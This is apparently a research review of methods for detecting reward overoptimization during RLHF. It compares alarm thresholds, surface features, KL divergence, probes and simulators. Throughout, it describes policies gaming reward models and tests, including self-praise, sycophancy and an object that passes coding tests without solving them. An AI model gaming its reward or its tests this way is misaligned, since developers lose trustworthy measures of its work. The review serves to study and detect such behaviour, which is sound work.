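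Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases, and none had enough reported evidence to meet their definition of success. Five showed a fall in true reward in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the reviewers' own tests. Papers on another 12 reported better policies but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. Papers on the remaining 13 did not isolate the method's effect on response quality. None of the papers on the 30 methods measured how the policy's confidence changed. Many of these methods may still work despite the missing evidence.

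### Thresholds that do not transfer

A threshold set on one run may be wrong for the next, most obviously when the reward model changes. In the rent study, policies exploited different features under different proxy reward models.

Averaging a feature over different kinds of prompt can also hide drift. After the length correction, four of the five reward models in Lamparth and colleagues' test favoured shorter responses to general requests, but all five favoured longer answers to maths problems. If a policy were trained against one of those four, response length could drift in opposite directions on the two kinds of prompt, and the changes could cancel out in the average.

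Settings that work early in a run can also fail later. Wang and colleagues chose the strength of their length penalty using 150-step trial runs, in which the penalty kept responses within 4% of their starting length. By step 600 of the main runs, responses had shrunk to 152 tokens, about a third below the starting length.

Even runs with identical settings can differ. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives an extreme example. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model rated itself from 0 to 9 after each answer, with no criteria, and GRPO used that number as the reward. The experiment included 60 runs of 600 steps, 30 for each of two ways of asking for the rating. All started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

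The 60 seeds produced policies with different surface features. Some policies claimed human-like feelings, some sounded like party loyalists, and others wrote hyphenated word salad or praised their own answers as complete and worth full marks. A self-praise detector tuned on one seed would have been useless on many others. Claims of consciousness were also hard to count, because many policies answered yes to almost any question.

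This does not show how much runs with different seeds vary in ordinary RLHF. The reward came from the policy itself, so it changed as the policy changed and could have magnified small early differences. The work also had no gold reward, and Zhong describes it as "mostly a toy project".

With a fixed reward model, runs with different seeds can give much more similar results. In the rent study's three ordinary runs with the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy, final length averaged 424 tokens with a standard deviation of 15. But three runs are too few to measure the spread well. If final lengths are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 8 to 94 tokens, so a developer could not safely use these runs to set a threshold two standard deviations above the mean. Seeds probably mattered more in the length-penalty experiment, where the 95% interval for trivia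 accuracy at λ = 8 ran from 29 to 52%. Sampling 1,000 questions would account for only about 3 points either way.

The best response is to set thresholds using several runs that share the new run's starting policy, reward model and prompts. Ten seeds would narrow the interval for the standard deviation to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate, but running them would take 300 to 350 processor-hours even for the rent study's small policies. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend testing a correction on at least two starting policies from different model families and reporting each result separately. For large models, repeated runs may take too much compute, and a developer could instead use a rough threshold only to decide when to collect gold scores. In all these settings, a feature becomes less useful as a warning once training penalizes it, because the policy can then keep that feature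 low while exploiting the reward model in other ways.

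## Which signals warn earliest

Changes in a surface feature can serve as a warning only if the developer decides before the run how much change should trigger an alarm. This threshold affects the timing of the alarm as much as the choice of feature does, because the same response-length curve can trigger an early or late alarm depending on the threshold. Developers can also set thresholds for KL divergence and other quantities they already record, so researchers can compare all these signals by the same measures.

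### From a trajectory to an alarm

An alarm needs a baseline and a limit on how far the feature may move from it. The baseline can be the feature's average over the first few checkpoints of the same run. This requires no extra runs, but all later growth then counts as suspicious, and the alarm cannot go off while the developer is still measuring the baseline. The developer can instead use the feature's path in earlier healthy runs, which allows for ordinary growth but requires training those runs.

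Let z(t) be the feature's distance from its baseline at checkpoint t, in standard deviations of its normal variation. The simplest rule triggers an alarm the first time z(t) exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 3. A cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control, adds up smaller excesses:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h. Subtracting the allowance k at each checkpoint cancels out ordinary fluctuations, and the maximum keeps S from falling below zero. With k = 0.5 and z values of 0.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.6, S goes from 0 to 0.6, 1.0 and 2.1. None of the z values comes near a threshold of 3, but S is already rising.

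The table gives the average number of checkpoints before each rule triggers an alarm, assuming the noise is normally distributed and independent across checkpoints.

| Lasting shift in the feature | Fixed threshold of 3 | Cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 740 | 940 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2 | 3 |

The cumulative sum detects a small, lasting shift much sooner than the fixed threshold, with slightly fewer false alarms. With checkpoints 10 steps apart, it takes about 100 steps to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation, compared with 440 for the fixed threshold. The fixed threshold is slightly faster at detecting a large, sudden jump.

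The independence assumption does not hold in real runs. If a healthy run's responses are slightly longer than the healthy average at every checkpoint, the cumulative sum keeps adding the same excess. Over 60 checkpoints, any constant excess above 0.58 times the standard deviation between runs would trigger the alarm, and about 28% of healthy runs would have an excess that large. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms on complete runs instead of relying on the figures in the table.

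Tracking many features causes further false alarms. If each of 20 independent features has a 5% chance of a false alarm during a healthy run, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. To keep the overall rate at or below 5%, the Bonferroni correction divides it by the number of features, which leaves 0.25% for each, but a handful of runs is too few to set a threshold that precisely.

A more practical correction is to fix the baseline and set the threshold at the largest z that any feature reached at any checkpoint in n further healthy runs. If the new run is healthy and resembles the others, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to have the largest z, so the false-alarm rate is 1/(n + 1), or 5% with 19 healthy runs. This works even when features are correlated, as surface features usually are. Adding a feature can raise the threshold but never lower it, so a dashboard of 20 features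 may warn later than one with three well-chosen ones.

### Scoring an alarm over whole runs

Three numbers describe how well an alarm works on a set of complete runs:

- Lead time is the step of the event minus the step of the first alarm, so a positive value means an early warning.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs in which the alarm goes off at any step.
- The miss rate is the share of unhealthy runs in which the alarm does not go off before the event.

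Lead time means little without the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. An alarm that always goes off at step 1 has the longest possible lead time and no misses, but its false-alarm rate is 100%. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a shared computing cluster on which some RLHF runs overoptimized and others stayed healthy. A rule that stopped runs at the halfway point caught every run that overoptimized but also stopped 64.5% of the healthy ones. Judged only by computing time saved, it was the best rule tested.

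Accurate detection does not guarantee early detection either. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that a model learns from narrow training. A run counted as dangerous once the rate of this behaviour reached 6%, and the alarm went off once the monitor's estimate of that rate reached 6%. In the 24 runs where both happened, the alarm was early in 4, on time in 16 and late in 4, with an average lead of 0.4 steps. These runs used supervised fine-tuning without a reward model, but a monitor can also detect a problem without anticipating it in reinforcement learning.

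Small samples make false-alarm rates very uncertain. If an alarm stays silent in all 10 healthy runs tested, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval).

### Headings and length in the invented run

Here is the invented run whose gold reward peaks at step 300, with two surface features added. The control run starts from the same policy but trains on gold reward.

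| Step | Gold reward | Headings | Headings in control | Length, in tokens | Length in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 220 | 220 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 300 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 6 | 3 | 400 | 390 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 10 | 4 | 520 | 500 |
| 400 | 0.85 | 12 | 4 | 640 | 560 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 13 | 4 | 700 | 600 |

Suppose the heading alarm goes off above 5 headings and the length alarm above 350 tokens. In the ordinary run, both go off at step 200, which is 100 steps before the gold peak. In the control run, the length alarm also goes off at step 200, but the heading alarm never goes off. A researcher who looked only at the ordinary run would rate the two features as equally good.

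Raising the length threshold does not fix the problem. The threshold must be at least 600 tokens to avoid a warning in the control run, but responses in the ordinary run do not exceed that length until step 400, 100 steps too late. Length hardly differs between the two runs before the gold peak, so no length threshold could give an early warning in the ordinary run without also giving one in the control run.

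More frequent checkpoints would help a little. If the heading count rises steadily between steps 100 and 200, it passes 5 near step 167, so checkpoints every 10 steps would give about 30 more steps of warning.

These numbers are an example of how to make the comparison, and real headings may behave differently. For instance, the small Qwen policies used more formatting when the researchers switched to better reward models, so an alarm based on headings could also go off in a healthy run.

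### Alarms that use gold scores

A developer who can get regular gold scores, or has a good benchmark, can use a simpler rule and stop when the score has fallen several times in a row. Zhang and colleagues propose stopping a run after two consecutive declines and keeping the best checkpoint. This alarm always comes after the peak. In the invented run, gold reward falls at steps 400 and 500, so the alarm comes at step 500, for a lead time of −200.

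That delay uses extra computing time but doesn't reduce model quality, because the developer can go back to the checkpoint from step 300. An early feature alarm is therefore most useful when gold scores are too expensive to collect at every checkpoint. The developer can start collecting them when the alarm goes off, and a false alarm then wastes some gold scores instead of ending a good run.

In the simulation, the two-decline rule caught 99.3% of the runs that overoptimized and stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. Evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

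The false-alarm rate is low because scores in the simulated healthy runs kept rising until the end. Real gold reward often levels off. When scores are flat apart from independent noise, any three in a row have a one in six chance of being in descending order, so this rule would soon stop a run that had merely plateaued. Zhang and colleagues mention the cumulative sum as a more sophisticated alternative, but prefer to count declines because operators can easily interpret the count.

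### KL divergence and entropy

KL divergence from the starting policy can be measured without gold scores, and most training software already records it. But it rises when responses improve as well as when the policy exploits the reward, so even training on gold reward increases it.

To use KL divergence as an alarm, the developer has to know the KL at which gold reward peaks. In the earlier example using Gao and colleagues' formula, the peak is at 20 nats for b = 0.4 and about 106 nats for b = 0.3, so a small error in estimating b can set the alarm far too early or too late.

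| Stopping point | Share of peak gain kept, b = 0.4 | Share of peak gain kept, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats | 100% | 80% |
| 106 nats | 38% | 100% |

In this example, a developer loses a fifth of the gain by stopping much too early and over three fifths by stopping much too late. A developer who is unsure of b should therefore choose a low threshold.

A KL penalty makes the alarm less useful. The policy settles at a distance that depends mostly on the penalty's strength, and *Evaluation Blindness* notes that KL divergence can stay within its configured limit while the policy exploits the reward model. The late rise in rent in the small Qwen policies tended to be larger where KL divergence had grown most, but a follow-up test found no consistent link with falling gold reward.

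Entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token:

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v, and the average runs over all positions in the responses. Entropy falls when the policy settles on one template for every response, which could accompany overoptimization. It also falls when the policy becomes rightly confident of the answer.

Entropy can move in either direction when training goes wrong. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30, and later versions whose entropy exploded. The book treats unstable entropy as a separate problem from rising reward with falling evaluation scores. It advises checking entropy, the spread of rewards and length for the first problem, and checking the reward's components and auditing the policy's behaviour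 for the second.

### Reward spread and a slowing proxy curve

Training already produces another signal, the spread of proxy rewards among responses to the same prompt. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports that late in training, reward models often give nearly identical scores to all the responses in a group because the responses have become similar. A developer might hope to use this narrowing as a sign that the policy has learned what it can and will soon start exploiting the reward model's errors.

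The covariance law shows that the narrowing and a slowing proxy curve are almost the same signal. Using proxy reward r as the feature gives

change in mean proxy reward ≈ η · Var_x(r)

where Var_x(r) is the variance of the reward among responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts. Proxy reward therefore slows down as its spread shrinks. (GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so its speed is proportional to the standard deviation.)

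Neither version of the signal shows when gold reward peaks. In the earlier example with quality and padding, the variance of proxy reward falls from 1.25 at the start to 0.45 at the gold peak, near step 232. The variance would follow the same path if readers did not mind padding, even though gold reward would then never fall.

Developers have long stopped training when the proxy reward levels off. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) sampled several responses to each prompt, fine-tuned the policy on the highest-reward response to each, and repeated the cycle until the reward converged. In the invented run, that rule would stop training far too late. Proxy reward gains 0.6 in the first 100 steps and still gains 0.1 in the last 100, by which time gold reward has been falling for 200 steps.

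Dong and colleagues also suggested monitoring the selected responses for reward hacking. That advice has proved sounder, because a feature that raises the proxy reward appears earlier among the highest-scoring responses than in a random sample.

Zhang and colleagues tested a related alarm that stopped a simulated run when its training loss improved by less than 2% over three checkpoints. It caught only 38% of the runs that overoptimized and stopped 25% of the healthy ones. This result follows largely from the simulation's design, which made the loss flatten at about the same point in both kinds of run. That assumption is plausible, because a policy that learns from a good reward also runs out of easy improvements.

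### Detectors compared on the same responses

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) come closest to comparing signals directly in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. They trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on four tasks, using two training methods and two AI judges, and sampled responses at 10 checkpoints in each of the 32 conditions. Three people labelled each of 1,200 cases as gaming the judge or not.

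Their own detector resembles the deletion test. It rewrites a response in a different format with the same content, and then with different wording in the same format. If s_f is the average drop in the judge's score from changing the format and s_c the drop from changing the wording, the gaming score is

G = s_f / (s_f + s_c)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A value above 0.6 counts as gaming. The full system combines this test with a check on reasoning and a tracker of how well the judge's scores correlate with human preferences.

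The table gives each method's F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that the method flags).

| Signal | F1 |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.53 |
| Bullets and headings | 0.57 |
| Probes of the model's internal activity | 0.65 |
| KL divergence | 0.65 |
| Disagreement among reward models | 0.69 |
| Correlation between judge and people | 0.69 |
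| Full system | 0.73 |

Length and formatting come last, but how far behind they are is unclear because the paper's figures for length are hard to reconcile. Its AUROC of 0.534 means that length ranks a random case of gaming above a random legitimate one about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. But the length detector's precision of 52% and recall of 55%, with gaming in 17% of cases, imply that it caught more than half of the gaming while flagging only about 10% of legitimate responses. Length could therefore be anything from nearly useless to fairly good in this test.

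The ranking also depends on the kind of exploit. The format test caught 76% of cases that relied on formatting but only 12 to 18% of confident inventions, sycophantic answers and fabricated citations. The correlation tracker caught 48% of the formatting cases and 67 to 71% of the others. It did better on the others because it uses human judgments of fresh responses, whereas surface features are measured without them.

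These scores measure detection in individual cases. Akter and colleagues report timing only for their own system, whose alarm came a median of three checkpoints before a decline that people could notice. The evidence for this lead time has two weaknesses. The published procedure reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms during them, but the two alarms described in detail came at checkpoints 3 and 4. Also, the decline counts as noticeable only when people prefer the policy's responses less than half the time. A policy that had reached a win rate of 60% would have passed its gold peak well before that, so an alarm three checkpoints before the decline could still come after the peak.

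*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) tested whether measurements at one checkpoint predict trouble at the next. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For each of 64 prompts, Abahana compared the responses at neighbouring checkpoints and counted a case as reward hacking if the proxy score rose while an AI judge's score fell. Abahana then used a statistical model to try to predict these cases from the earlier checkpoint's scores, KL divergence, length, repetition and variety of vocabulary.

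It ranked a random hacking case above a random non-hacking case 82% of the time, but hacking cases were rare. The published rates imply that it flagged about 180 of the 576 test cases, including 30 of the 38 hacking cases, so most of its flags were wrong. Its flags would therefore be suitable for choosing which responses to send to a better judge, as Abahana proposes, but not for deciding whether to stop a run.

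The best single predictor was a high judge score at the earlier checkpoint, and a low proxy score also raised the predicted risk. Chance would produce both patterns, because an unusually high judge score tends to fall at the next checkpoint and an unusually low proxy score tends to rise. Regression to the mean may therefore explain part of the model's success.

Length was the strongest predictor among the text features, with longer responses carrying more risk. But responses became shorter between checkpoints in both the hacking cases and the others, so length seems to have distinguished the prompts or responses at risk rather than rising over training. Higher KL divergence went with slightly lower predicted risk. The test cases came from the same prompts and runs as the training cases, so accuracy on a new run could be worse.

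### Hidden states and direct questions

A model's internal activity could in principle change before its responses do. In their work on a reward model called InfoRM, Miao and colleagues flag overoptimization when the reward model's internal representations of responses deviate from their usual pattern.

For simple exploits, examining a policy's internal activity may work no better than checking its output. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a half-billion-parameter model trained on arithmetic with a bug planted in the reward checker. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, detected the exploit almost perfectly, but so did string matching on the output. The model learned only obvious exploits, so the experiment doesn't show how probes would do on subtle ones.

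Larger models give some evidence of a real precursor. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models with GRPO against an incomplete set of tests that a program could pass without solving the problem, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to any answer. The share of these proxy tests passed rose to 86%, while the share of gold tests passed peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

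Each checkpoint was asked three questions about given solutions: whether the solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how, if at all, it exploited the tests. AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 5. Scores rose first for judging correctness, then for predicting the test results, and then for explaining exploits. All three rose before exploitation became frequent and sustained. Checkpoints with high scores but little visible exploitation tended to lead to heavy exploitation later.

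This gives early warning of exploitation, but exploitation may start after the gold reward has peaked. It also depends on the policy being able to explain an exploit when asked, and a policy that adds headings because they earn reward may have nothing to explain.

On one sorting problem in the same experiment, the policy was already submitting the trick object at step 40, apparently treating it as a proper solution. Its reasoning did not state that the object failed to solve the problem until step 140. A simple text search for that kind of object would have found the exploit at step 40, if the developer had known to look for it.

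*Towards Effective Theory of LLMs* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) introduces Representational Effective Theory, which compresses a model's changing internal activity into a small set of broad states. These states can be used to predict behaviour such as sycophancy early. "Early" seems to mean early in the model's processing of a response, so the result doesn't show that the states would change at an earlier training checkpoint.

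Another approach estimates how likely an exploit is before the policy produces it often enough to measure its rate directly. The research group EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of a model on exploits, used the copy's reasoning to steer the original towards exploits, and corrected the estimates for that steering. Early in training, the method underestimated the true rate by orders of magnitude. An alarm with a threshold on the absolute rate would therefore go off much too late, though a trend in the estimates might still be informative.

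### Predicting the onset before training

SimHack tries to give the longest possible warning, by predicting before a run starts when at least half of its responses will exploit a loophole. Deng and colleagues built it as a simulator of training on coding tasks. For every prompt, it stores the probabilities that the policy will solve the task, exploit the loophole or do something else. Each simulated step has two parts:

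1. Draw responses to some of the prompts from these probabilities.
2. Update the probabilities for all prompts, so that a rewarded exploit on one task can make exploits more likely on others.

The sizes of these updates come from real reference runs. The researchers fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy, then used it to predict runs of a 4-billion-parameter policy under eight training recipes. Each recipe's predictions required some responses from the untrained policy but no training.

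| Prediction from | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 24% | 0.67 |

The SimHack simulator was more accurate than five real runs, which were few enough for chance to distort their median. A cautious developer would care more about an early estimate of onset, such as the step by which a fifth of runs have reached it. For that estimate, SimHack's error score was only slightly better, at 0.079 against 0.083 for the real runs.

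Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose the order of training prompts. They designed four orders that it predicted would delay exploitation, and compared them in real training with a random order and three standard ones. With the designed orders, exploitation began 97% later on average, and accuracy before that point was about 5% higher in relative terms. Starting with easy prompts made exploitation begin earlier, probably because the hard prompts then come together later, when few correct solutions compete with the exploits.

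SimHack cannot replace tracking surface features. It needs a detector for the exploit to label its reference runs, so it covers only loopholes that the developer already knows about. It also predicts a late event, the point at which half of the responses are exploits, and gold reward may have peaked long before then. Forecasting is harder still for a learned reward model. The covariance forecasts by Wang and colleagues ranked edited reward models well over the first 30 steps, but that ranking had reversed by step 200.

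### How far a ranking can go

No known study compares many surface features by how long before the gold score peaks they give warning. Akter and colleagues come closest, but they compare the features only as detectors. The evidence therefore supports only a rough ordering of surface features, with large gaps.

Headings and lists are the best signals to try first. They are common from the start, so drift can be detected early, and a short program can count them in every response. However, they can raise false alarms, because formatting also increased in runs that were improving.

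Length moves just as early, but there is more evidence against using it as a warning. It grew under gold reward in two studies, and it did worst in the comparison by Akter and colleagues. A length alarm makes sense mainly when the developer has control runs that show how much growth to expect.

Repetition and relevance to the question may produce fewer false alarms. In Kim and Seo's experiment, both got worse in the policy trained on length and hardly changed in the one trained on gold reward. Those measurements came from finished policies, so it is unknown how early either signal would give a warning.

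Rare features such as self-praise probably give late warning. In the runs with planted biases, self-praise had the latest onset and did the most damage. Stated confidence, invented details and deflected questions could be very informative for some reward models, but measuring them requires special test questions, and the studies that used those questions tested only finished policies.

The missing experiment is feasible for small models. Ten ordinary runs and ten controls like those in the rent study would take roughly 600 to 700 processor-hours, plus the gold scores needed to train the controls. If each alarm's threshold were set at the most extreme value in the controls, its expected false-alarm rate would be about 9%. The ordinary runs would then show which features still crossed their thresholds before the gold peak.
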